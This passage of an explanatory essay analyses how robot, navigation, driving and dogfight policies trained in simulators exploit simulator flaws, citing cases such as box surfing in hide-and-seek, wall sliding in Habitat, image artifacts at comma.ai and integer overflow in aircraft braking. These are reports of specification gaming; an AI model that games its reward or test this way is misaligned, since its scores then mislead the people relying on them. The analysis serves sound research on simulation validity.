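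False contacts sometimes helped the policy too. Zhou and colleagues replayed LingBot-VA's recorded actions while limiting how fast the engine could push the object out. Of 40 failures that contained a false contact, 21 became successes, but 10 of the 19 successes that contained one became failures. In some of the original episodes, the can may have flown out and landed back in the basket. Reinforcement learning in this engine would reward successes caused by the error and penalize failures caused by it, so a policy could learn to place objects where the error helps.

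The size of the error depends on an engine's settings as well as its design. Zhou and colleagues placed a can in a basket at 300 positions, with no robot present. The can flew out from 91% of the positions in PhysX with RoboTwin's settings, and from 5% in MuJoCo with its default settings. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates bodies to 0.1 metres per second reduced its rate to zero, while making MuJoCo's contacts react faster raised its rate to 42%.

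In another benchmark, RoboLab, objects sometimes stuck to a gripper after it had opened. An automatic rule flagged this in 179 of 4,800 episodes, and half of the 20 flagged clips that the researchers checked showed an object sticking to the gripper or passing through it. Leaving out the flagged episodes slightly raised the success rates of both policies tested, so the fault had not helped them overall. Those policies had learned from real robot data, but training a policy to lift objects in the simulator could have rewarded it for using sticky contacts.

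### Numbers too large to store

Computers store many numbers with a fixed number of digits. In an *overflow*, a result too large for those digits can wrap around to a small value, as an old car's odometer returns to zero.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the controller adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly with little stress on the airframe, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

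Lehman and colleagues describe aircraft-braking controllers that commanded so much force that the force calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Zero force meant no stress, so a controller that would have braked a real aircraft with enormous force got a perfect score. Overflow can therefore give the worst behaviour the best score, whereas small errors in friction or contact usually only shift a score.

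Researchers sent in these stories in response to a call for anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues picked 32, mostly for being surprising, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

### Rules written for games

Some errors come from code that was never meant to be realistic. In the 2005 video game NERO, players train robots by putting obstacles in their way. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk up vertical walls. The developers had to fix the bug before the robots would go around the walls.

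In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in an area with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders got a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. Seekers later used ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them in place.

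After 380 million games, about 270 million after the hiders began locking the ramps, the seekers were riding on boxes. They moved a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surfed" it to the shelter. The researchers had thought that locking the ramps would be the last strategy.

This worked because a player's movement action applied a force directly to its body, whether or not it was touching the ground. A player standing on a box could therefore hold the box and move both of them. A person standing on a real box has only the box to push against, so pushing their body forward pushes the box backward. The hiders eventually countered by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

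Hiders also exploited the engine by pushing ramps into a corner at just the right angle, which sent the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection of such cases, quotes the OpenAI team's account of this exploit.

Nobody intended these players to control real robots, so the experiment has no real-world failure rate to compare with the simulated one. It shows that an exploit can appear long after behaviour seems to have settled, so a team that inspects a policy for exploits has to inspect it again after further training.

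### Sliding along walls in Habitat

A collision rule of this kind caused a measurable gap between simulated and real results in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) ran the same policies in a real room and in a simulated copy of it. In the task, taken from a 2019 competition held in Habitat, a robot must reach a point in an unfamiliar space and stop within 20 centimetres of it. At each step it can move 25 centimetres forward, turn, or stop.

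When a simulated robot ran into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the wall. Many simulators and video games do this because it makes movement smooth for human players. The real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

The competition's main score, *success weighted by path length* (SPL), rewarded sliding. It is the average over episodes of

S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

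where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible route, and p is the distance the robot travelled. Sliding helped because a robot could keep making progress after a collision, without planning a route clear of the obstacle. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end, even if that line went through a wall, so p came out too short.

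Suppose the shortest route around a corner is 5 metres. A policy that keeps its distance from the wall and travels 6 metres scores 0.83. A policy that scrapes around the corner with a measured path of 5 metres scores 1, but on the real robot it stops at the corner and scores 0.

Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles. They tested nine policies with different sensors and training settings. Each policy drove five routes per arrangement, three times each, in both the simulated room and the real one. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

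With the competition's settings, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. To summarize how well simulation predicts reality, the researchers introduced the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC). It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated scores sᵢ and real scores rᵢ:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

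where s̄ and r̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. For success rates, the SRCC was 0.18. Turning sliding off raised it to 0.844. For SPL, the change was from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of rank inversions, pairs of policies whose order differs between simulation and reality, fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

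The table shows the SPL of each policy in the laboratory room. "Predicted depth" means that a neural network estimated distances from a colour image.

| Sensor | Motor noise in training | Sliding in training | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.5 | Off | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Depth | 1.0 | Off | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Predicted depth | 0.5 | Off | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
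| Predicted depth | 1.0 | Off | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Colour | 0.5 | Off | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Colour | 1.0 | Off | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Depth | 0 | On | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Predicted depth | 0 | On | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Colour | 0 | On | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

With sliding on, the simulator overstated SPL by 0.10 on average. With sliding off, it understated SPL by 0.05.

Kadian and colleagues attribute the gap largely to policies that learned to exploit sliding. The table supports this only in part, because just three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on. The competition simulator overstated the SPL of those three by an average of 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the other six. That difference fits the explanation, though the three had also trained without motor noise. The other six mostly scored too high as well, even though they had trained without sliding; allowing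 sliding during testing helps any policy that collides with obstacles.

One policy did better in reality than in the competition simulator, with an SPL of 0.53 against 0.37. Its simulated score was the same without sliding, so some other error must have made the simulated task too hard for it. If this policy were excluded, the SRCC for SPL would be about 0.79 with sliding and 0.91 without sliding, a much smaller improvement than when it is included.

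The researchers chose the better setting by trying 22 combinations, with sliding on or off at each of eleven levels of motor noise, and keeping the one with the highest SRCC. The score of 0.844 comes from the same nine policies and real runs used in that search, so it is probably somewhat too high. The bias may be small, since there were few combinations and there is a good physical reason for turning sliding off. But the researchers did not test whether the setting also predicts the performance of new policies.

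The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only nine policies. The standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844, and −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18.

The SRCC is useful for choosing between policies, but even a perfect SRCC doesn't show how often the chosen policy will fail. If a simulator raised every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points, the correlation would be 1 even though every simulated failure rate would be 30 points too low.

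### Success with implausible drawers

Errors can also come from the simulated objects. A model of a cabinet needs values for the mass of its drawer and for the friction, stiffness and damping of its joint, but 3D object libraries usually leave these out. Pham (2026), in *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, compared four ways of filling them in for nine objects with moving parts. One used values specified by people, with defaults for any they left out. Two used estimates from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. The fourth, Pham's own method, corrected such estimates by checking the object in a simulator.

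Pham then trained a simulated robot arm by reinforcement learning to operate each object. On the task of closing a cabinet drawer, the policies succeeded 100% of the time with all four versions, even though three of the four drawers were unrealistic. Only the drawer from Pham's method moved smoothly and stayed shut. The hand-specified drawer resisted being closed, and the two based on uncorrected estimates rebounded or oscillated. The policies compensated by pushing repeatedly.

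The cabinet was an exception. Poor physics prevented learning on most of the other eight tasks. With the hand-specified objects, the policies failed every time on all eight, and their average success rate over all nine tasks was 11%, compared with 98% for Pham's method.

Policies trained on real robot data also did worse with the simulated objects than with real ones. One, π0.5, succeeded in 67% of real trials, but in only 45% of simulated trials with Pham's objects and 9% with the hand-specified ones. Unlike the reinforcement learning policies, these policies could not adapt to the simulator's errors.

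## Idealized sensors and motors

A simulator with perfect physics can still give a policy better sensing and control than a real robot has. The simulator stores every position and speed as an exact number, so the easiest design passes those numbers directly to the policy and carries out its commands exactly and immediately. A real robot has to estimate these quantities from its sensors, and its motors respond late and with limited force.

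A policy can do worse on the real system than in the simulator for two reasons. The first is *mismatch*, where the real system is harder for any policy, even one that wasn't trained in the simulator. The second is *exploitation*, where the policy learned to rely on the idealization during training, so its performance drops more than that of other policies would. A team can measure mismatch once, with almost any policy, and allow for it afterwards, but exploitation can change with every training run.

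### Image flaws that reveal the answer

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of simulator exploitation at comma.ai, which develops driver-assistance software. One of the company's simulators starts from video of a real drive. To show what the camera would have seen from half a metre further left, it estimates the distance to every point in the picture and redraws the points from the new position.

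Redrawing leaves visible flaws. Some of the distances are wrong, the simulator has to estimate what was hidden in the original picture, and reflections don't move as they should. The flaws get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, so Goff and colleagues typically keep it within four metres.

During training, the policy drives in this simulator and learns to predict the steering that another network recommends. The other network is also given the recorded car's position a few seconds later, so it recommends steering back towards the human driver's path. The further the car has drifted, the larger the correction. The flaws also grow with that distance, so the policy learned to infer the correction from them, which Goff and colleagues call cheating.

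In this simulator, a policy can always tell that the car is off course by detecting flaws in the picture, because every off-course picture contains them. A real camera doesn't produce these flaws, however far the car has drifted. With a real camera, a policy that relied on them alone would treat a clean picture as a sign that it was on course and keep drifting. More simulated episodes couldn't reveal the problem, because the simulator cannot draw a clean picture from an off-course position.

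Goff and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much information the policy can take from each picture, to roughly 700 bits. They do this by adding random noise to the outputs of the network that processes the images. A noisy number can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

bits, which is one bit when the signal is three times as strong as the noise. The hope is that the policy will spend its 700 bits on the road and have none left for the flaws. The limit doesn't guarantee this, because the useful part of the flaws is tiny. It takes only about six bits to give a drift of up to four metres either way to the nearest ten centimetres.

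The policy trained with this limit passed all 24 tests of returning to a good lane position and all 20 lane changes in MetaDrive, a conventional driving simulator that doesn't redraw recorded video. A policy trained only on recordings of human driving passed 5 of the lane-position tests and 8 of the lane changes, even though it was slightly better at predicting recorded trajectories. On real roads, 500 users made 47,047 trips with the policy trained with the limit over about two months, and it steered for 48% of the distance. That percentage measures how much people used the system rather than how often it failed. Goff and colleagues give no results for a policy trained without the limit, so the size of the original effect is unknown.

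### Motors without delay or limits

Delay can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose a controller corrects an error e in a joint's angle by turning the joint at a speed of k × e. Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly, and a larger k shrinks it faster. The error falls to 5% of its starting value in 0.6 seconds with k = 5 per second, and in 0.15 seconds with k = 20 per second. Training that rewards quick corrections will therefore produce a k of 20 or higher.

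Now suppose that the real robot's sensor readings are d = 0.1 seconds old when the motor acts on them. The error then follows

de/dt = −k × e(t − d)

and it dies out only if k × d is less than π/2, or about 1.57. For k = 5 the product is 0.5, so the joint overshoots a little and settles. For k = 20 it is 2, and the joint swings back and forth with growing force until something stops it. The simulator never shows this, because it contains no delay. A cautious engineer's choice of 5 would have survived the same error, so the failure at 20 is exploitation.

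Simulated motors may also be too strong. In a simple electric motor, the available torque falls linearly from its maximum at standstill to zero at top speed, so at 80% of top speed the motor can supply only a fifth of the maximum. If the simulator ignores this, training can settle on a gait that needs half the maximum torque at that speed, and the real motor will supply only 40% of the torque required. The robot fish described earlier had a related problem, since its policy commanded an oscillation that the real motor doesn't reproduce.

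Engineers can avoid these errors if they know about them. Goff and colleagues simulate a delayed steering response, as well as wind and other disturbances, so that their policies learn to cope with them. Policies trained in simulation have also worked on physical legged robots. Kadian and colleagues cite two examples, one by Tan and colleagues, who randomized the simulator, and one by Hwangbo and colleagues.

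### Looking for objects in real homes

The best figures for comparing exploitation with mismatch come from tests of robots that search for household objects. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) sent a wheeled robot called Stretch into six unfamiliar homes to find things like a bed, a toilet or a potted plant. The robot succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the object.

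The study tested three systems. The *end-to-end* policy was a neural network that turned camera images directly into moves, with help from another network that labelled the objects in each image. The *modular* system put the labelled objects on an overhead map of the home. A trained network then chose where on the map to go, and ordinary planning software worked out the moves. The *classical* system used the same kind of map but always headed for the nearest unexplored area.

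In 60 real episodes each, the modular system succeeded 90% of the time and the classical one 80%, compared with 81% and 78% in simulation. The end-to-end policy that drove in the six homes succeeded 23% of the time, down from 48% in simulation. Gervet and colleagues report this drop as 77% to 23%, but the 77% is the simulation score of a different version of the policy, which failed in all ten of its real episodes.

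Gervet and colleagues chose between four versions by testing them in one home and in a simulated copy of it. The table's success rates are based on ten episodes per system in each of the last two columns and 1,093 in the benchmark.

| System | Camera settings in training | Images used to train the labeller | Reinforcement learning | Simulated benchmark | Simulated copy of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
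| End-to-end 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated | Yes | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| End-to-end 2 | Robot's | Simulated | Yes | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| End-to-end 3 | Robot's | Real | Yes | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| End-to-end 4 | Robot's | Real | No | 48% | 50% | 30% |
| Modular | – | Real | Exploration only | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Classical | – | Real | No | 78% | 80% | 90% |

Versions 3 and 4 both learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in the simulator, and version 3 then had another 150 million steps of reinforcement learning there. The extra training raised the success rate from 50% to 60% in the copied home, but in the real home the rate was 10% with it and 30% without it. The gap between simulation and reality was therefore 20 points without the extra training and 50 points with it. If the real home had simply been harder for every policy, the gap should have been about the same for both versions.

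This looks like exploitation, but the evidence is weak. The real-world rates are one success in ten and three in ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gervet and colleagues also don't identify what the policy learned to rely on.

The end-to-end policies perform poorly partly because simulated rooms look different from real ones. The difference is large enough that an image-labelling network loses accuracy when it is trained on one kind of image and tested on the other. On a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1, a network trained on real images scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones.

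The depth sensor is a clearer case of mismatch, because the simulated benchmark assumed perfect depth readings. In the real homes, noise in the readings sometimes made an open doorway look blocked, and a mirror could make a second bed appear on the map. Depth errors caused five of the modular system's six real failures and six of the classical system's twelve. The classical system had no exploration policy trained in a simulator, but depth errors made both systems fail in about a tenth of their episodes, so there is no sign that training with perfect depth made the problem worse.

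The modular system did better in reality than in simulation because the simulator had other errors that made the task too hard. In simulation, the system failed in 18.6% of benchmark episodes. Objects that it failed to label correctly, often because of poor scans, accounted for 10.1 percentage points of that rate, and narrow passages in the scanned floor plans accounted for another 5.5. Gervet and colleagues found neither problem among the real failures. Without these two problems, the simulated failure rate would have been about 3%, compared with 10% in the real homes, so better scans alone would have made the simulator more realistic but its failure rate too low.

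The modular system's exploration network was also trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, so that kind of training doesn't always transfer badly. Its input was a map with cells five centimetres wide, which looks much the same in real and simulated homes. The network never received the simulated images, so it couldn't learn their quirks.

### Perfect knowledge of the opponent

In August 2020, an AI pilot called Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*, Falco received perfect information about both aircraft, which let it make full use of its precise control.

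The scoring rewarded that precision. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, rather than by firing a gun. Falco, which the company Heron Systems had trained on at least four billion examples, attacked aggressively from the start and often took shots while the aircraft were flying towards each other. If a real sensor misjudged the opponent's direction by one degree, such a shot could miss. The simulator had no sensors, so it could not record that failure. It also left out the training rule that keeps aircraft at least 500 feet apart, which both sides routinely broke.

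*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), from the laboratory that built the simulator, describes a virtual-reality display intended to give the human pilot the same information as the agents. The pilot still had to read the display, while the agents received the numbers directly.

Falco's tactics fit the idealization so well that it is reasonable to suspect Falco exploited it, but the 5–0 score can't confirm this. Confirming it would require comparing Falco with an agent trained on imperfect sensor data, with both agents flying on such data.

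Later flights on a real aircraft kept much of the idealization. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that AI agents can fly with a safety pilot on board. In its first such flights, in December 2022, the agents faced simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft sent each other their positions and movements over a data link, which a real enemy would not do. The programme's manager told The War Zone and other outlets that this data was noisier than a simulator's (*Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*). The Air Force declined to name the winner, so there is no real result to compare with the simulated 5–0.

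The agents began using real sensors only recently. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that in April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to intercept a training jet. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. The failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts, and an intercept is simpler than a dogfight. In July 2026, DARPA and the Air Force started flying agents on F-16s that keep their ordinary sensors. The DARPA manager in charge told Aerospace America that agents in the earlier X-62A tests had "perfect" information.

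A real-world test can therefore share an idealization with the simulator and miss the same failures. Something similar happened in the indoor navigation experiments by Kadian and colleagues. Their simulated robot always knew its exact position. The real robot's position estimate, based on its wheel and motion sensors, was off by about 40 centimetres on average, and the robot had to stop within 20 centimetres of its goal. The researchers replaced its arm with a laser scanner, which cut the error to about seven centimetres. That was sensible for a study of collisions and vision, but the real scores apply to a robot with the scanner. Without it, this mismatch would often have caused any policy that used its position to decide where to stop to miss the goal.

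### Adding noise

Training with noisy sensor readings and unreliable motors in simulation keeps a policy from depending on perfect ones. This works when the simulated noise resembles the real noise. In the 1990s, for example, behaviour transferred best to small Khepera robots when the simulator used the noise level measured on the real robots. But the simulated noise, like the rest of the simulator, can be inaccurate.

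Gervet and colleagues trained a policy with a ready-made model of depth noise in indoor scenes, and it performed worse in the real world. They had no noise model for their own camera, and they suspect that the ready-made one didn't match it.

A model of motor noise may be inaccurate even if it is built from measurements of the right type of robot. Kadian and colleagues used a model that other researchers had built by tracking how far the robot moved after each command. When they varied the noise level in their test simulator, it predicted real performance best with no noise, which led them to doubt the model.

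Training with noise had mixed results in the same study. On the real robot, policies that used depth did better when trained with the full measured noise than with none, while the colour-camera policy did worse. The policies trained without noise had also trained with wall sliding on, so noise may not explain the differences. Gervet and colleagues later left motor noise out of their training because, they write, this study had found that it hurt real performance. However, that study's best policy on the real robot had trained with full noise.

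Many noise models draw a fresh, independent error for every reading. A policy with memory can learn to reduce these errors by averaging readings, because the typical error of an average of n readings is 1/√n times that of a single reading. If position readings had independent errors of about 40 centimetres, averaging 16 of them would reduce the error to about 10 centimetres, close enough to stop at the goal. But errors in a real robot's wheel sensors build up as it drives, so 16 readings in a row are all off by nearly the same amount. Averaging them leaves the error at about 40 centimetres, so a policy that passed in the noisy simulator would fail on the robot.

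A better noise model would give each simulated episode its own lasting error, such as a slowly drifting position estimate, so the policy could learn to check its position against landmarks. That still wouldn't prepare the policy for mirrors, which cause errors that depend on where the robot is standing and what the mirror reflects. To train for those errors, the simulator has to include mirrors and calculate what the depth sensor would read when pointed at one.

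## Scripted and simulated road users, partners and opponents

People are hard to simulate because they react to what the policy does. When a self-driving car forces its way into a lane, the driver behind may brake in time, brake late or not notice at all. The simulated collision rate depends on which of these reactions the simulator includes. To simulate other drivers, developers usually replay recordings of real traffic, write rules for each driver, train a neural network to imitate people, or fill the simulation with copies of the policy.

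### Replayed traffic

*Log replay* moves every car except the policy's along the path that a real car took in a recording. It is one of two traffic modes in nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of driving in four cities. The movements are realistic, but the replayed cars do not react to what the policy does.

Replaying recorded drivers hides some failures. Suppose a recorded driver slowed down to let another car merge. In the replay, that driver slows down at the same moment no matter how late or abruptly the policy merges, so the policy gets a gap that a real driver might not have left.

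Log replay also produces failures that would not happen on a road. If the policy stops for an obstacle that the original driver steered around, the replayed car behind drives into the policy's car. nuPlan reduces this problem by penalizing only collisions that are the policy's fault.

Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths even in the nuPlan mode where cars react. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, explains that pedestrians and cyclists are often uncooperative and therefore hard to model.

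### The Intelligent Driver Model

In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other cars follow the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the car ahead:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

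Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, a its maximum acceleration and s the gap to the car ahead. The exponent δ is usually 4. The desired gap s* is

s* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap at a standstill, T the time the driver likes to keep to the car ahead, Δv the speed at which the gap is closing, and b a comfortable rate of braking. On an empty road the last term of the first equation vanishes, and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap is much smaller than s*, that term dominates and the car brakes.

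Suppose an IDM car is driving at its desired speed of 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 metres and T = 1.5 seconds. The policy's car cuts in 7 metres ahead at only 10 metres per second. The desired gap jumps to

s* = 2 + 15 × 1.5 + 15 × 5 / (2√2) ≈ 51 metres

and the acceleration becomes 1 − 1 − (51/7)², or about −53 m/s². That is over five times the acceleration of gravity, while a real car on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s². But even if the simulator limits braking to 8 m/s², the IDM car slows to 10 metres per second with more than 5 metres to spare.

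A human driver needs time to react, and the gap closes by 5 metres every second until they brake. A driver who brakes as hard as the IDM car but one second later avoids the collision by less than half a metre, and one who takes a second and a half to react hits the other car before braking. The IDM car reacts instantly, so this cut-in never causes a collision in the simulator. Unless the reward penalizes small gaps, training will favour cutting in whenever it saves time.

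IDM cars can also make simulated driving harder than real driving. They react only to what is ahead of them in their own lane. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) points out that IDM cars ignore a car trying to merge from the next lane, then brake too hard if it merges anyway. At junctions, they may drive into the path of a car that a human would have let through. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) measured a collision rate of 2.33% for one driving policy among IDM cars and 1.45% for the same policy among cars controlled by a neural network.

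### Learned traffic

Those networks learn from recordings. One of them, SMART, works much like a language model, but instead of the next word it predicts the next half-second of movement for every car in the scene. Over eight seconds, SMART's cars were off the real paths by an average of 0.75 metres, which Hagedorn and colleagues compare with an earlier published figure of 9.6 metres for IDM cars. (Aviation has long used a statistical version of this idea, drawing simulated encounters between aircraft from models of recorded flights.)

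Imitation works best in situations common in the recordings. Few recorded drivers had to deal with a car cutting in 7 metres ahead at two thirds of their speed, so a network's reaction to it is largely extrapolated. But a policy still in training may try such manoeuvres thousands of times.

### Replacing the traffic in nuPlan

Both of these 2025 studies replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones and tested existing *planners*, the policies that choose a car's path. For the learned cars, Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, and Peng and colleagues used a *diffusion model*, a network that generates paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. The table gives scores out of 100 on nuPlan's hard test scenarios. A scenario scores zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise, the score reflects progress, comfort and safe distances.

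| Planner | How it was made | SMART study: IDM traffic | SMART study: SMART traffic | Diffusion study: IDM traffic | Diffusion study: diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and imitation | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 41 | 38 | 49 | 56 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 43 | 41 | 43 | 46 |
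| PlanTF | Imitation | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 85 | 82 | – | – |
| Replay of the human driver | Recording | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

Planners that use rules lost points in both studies. The four planners in the table that imitate people lost 1 to 5 points in SMART traffic but gained 3 to 13 in diffusion traffic, which reverses some rankings. PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 15 points among IDM cars and stays well ahead among SMART cars, but loses to it by 6 among diffusion cars.

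Diffusion traffic probably stays closer to the recording than SMART traffic does, which may explain this result. In the last row, the human driver's original path, replayed without any reaction to the simulated traffic, scores far better in diffusion traffic than in SMART traffic. In Peng and colleagues' simulator, a learned model controls only the cars that interact most with the planner, and the rest replay their recorded paths. Traffic that follows the recording would favour planners that drive as the recorded human did.

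The scoring may add to the effect. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that some of nuPlan's measures penalize any departure from what the recorded human did, even if the planner drives well. It argues that this partly explains the changes in both studies. Both studies show how much a score depends on the simulated traffic, but neither tested the planners on real roads, so they can't show which traffic gives the right score.

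On nuPlan's standard test scenarios, which are easier, Hagedorn and colleagues found that imitation planners lost an average of 5.2 points, hybrids 3.3 and planners that use only rules 2.0. Many planners still did better among SMART cars in lane changes and some turns, because SMART cars react to vehicles in other lanes.

Most of these planners had never trained among IDM cars, so their losses provide little evidence about simulator exploitation. Imitation planners learn from recordings, and *CaRL* (2025) notes that they already have trouble when traffic reacts to them. The paper's own planner, also called CaRL, is a better test because it trained with reinforcement learning among nuPlan's IDM cars.

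CaRL's score fell by only 3 points when SMART replaced IDM, from 93 to 90 on the standard scenarios and from 85 to 82 on the hard ones, and was still the highest on both. On the standard scenarios, the loss came mainly from slower progress and smaller safety margins, while the collision score improved by about one point. If CaRL had learned to rely on IDM cars braking for it, its collision score should have fallen.

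In very dense traffic, CaRL's score for lane changes fell from 66 to 29. Hagedorn and colleagues take this as a sign that CaRL depends on the traffic it trained with. But two imitation planners trained on recordings fell from 61 to 0 in the same test. The test had only ten scenarios, and the lane change was often impossible among cars controlled by SMART. CaRL's lower score could therefore be due to a harder task just as well as to exploitation of its training traffic.

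### Training against copies

Testing a policy only against the scripted opponent it trained with can hide large weaknesses. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated robot trained only against one scripted opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1. It lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent with the same settings that had also trained against copies of itself (*self-play*).

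Self-play gives a policy opponents that improve as it does, but they all behave the way it does. Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road where no rule sets which side to take. They pass safely if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. Training against copies settles on one side, say the right, and the simulated collision rate falls to zero. A second training run may settle on the left. If each run settles on a side at random, half of all pairs of separately trained policies will crash every time they meet, although none of them crashes with its own copies.

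Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured this effect in driving. They trained policies by self-play in the driving simulator PufferDrive for 100 billion steps, summed over all cars, and tested them in 1,000 busy scenes from recorded traffic. A policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The rate with IDM cars did not steadily improve as training went on. The gap was even larger for a policy trained with a more detailed reward.

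Part of the gap may arise because the copies are easy to drive among. In the table, "copies" means traffic controlled by the self-play policy, and scores are out of 100.

| Planner | Among the copies | Among IDM cars | Among SMART cars | Among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59 | 45 | 47 | 37 |
| PDM-Closed | 29 | 24 | 30 | 21 |
| IDM | 21 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The self-play policy scored about 32% higher among its copies than among IDM cars. PDM-Closed scored 21% higher and the simple IDM planner 36% higher, although neither had trained with the copies. These scores also cover comfort, lane position and reaching the goal, so they can't show how much of the tenfold difference in collisions comes from shared habits. Comparing all the planners' collision rates in the same two kinds of traffic would show this.

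New scenes alone seem to affect failure rates much less than new drivers do. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports collision rates of 0.38% in the scenes used for training and 0.44% in new ones.

More varied training also helps with unfamiliar drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play policies caused collisions with IDM cars 42.8% of the time after training on 10 maps and 3.8% after training on 50,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving lowered the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%.

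### GIGAFLOW

The best-known self-play result in driving comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without recordings of human driving. They report that it drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents (collisions or leaving the road).

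Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, and the same neural network controlled all of them. The simulator gave each one its own size, destination and reward weights so that they wouldn't all drive alike. The weight on collisions or red lights, for example, could be large for one road user and small for another. Each could observe its own weights but not the others', so it couldn't rely on another driver to give way. Up to 5% of road users sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments.

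The test that produced the 17.5-year figure was much easier. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set all 50 drivers in each world to be cautious. They also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, let the policy make decisions more often, and made each car behave as if it were slightly larger. The figure therefore shows that cautious copies of this policy rarely hit each other or leave the road in a version of their training simulator. That result is useful for anyone who needs stable simulated traffic, and the researchers present it that way.

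The simulated result does not show how often the policy would crash among people. For reference, the paper notes that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But those drivers share the road with inattentive, impatient and drunk drivers, and the simulated test had none.

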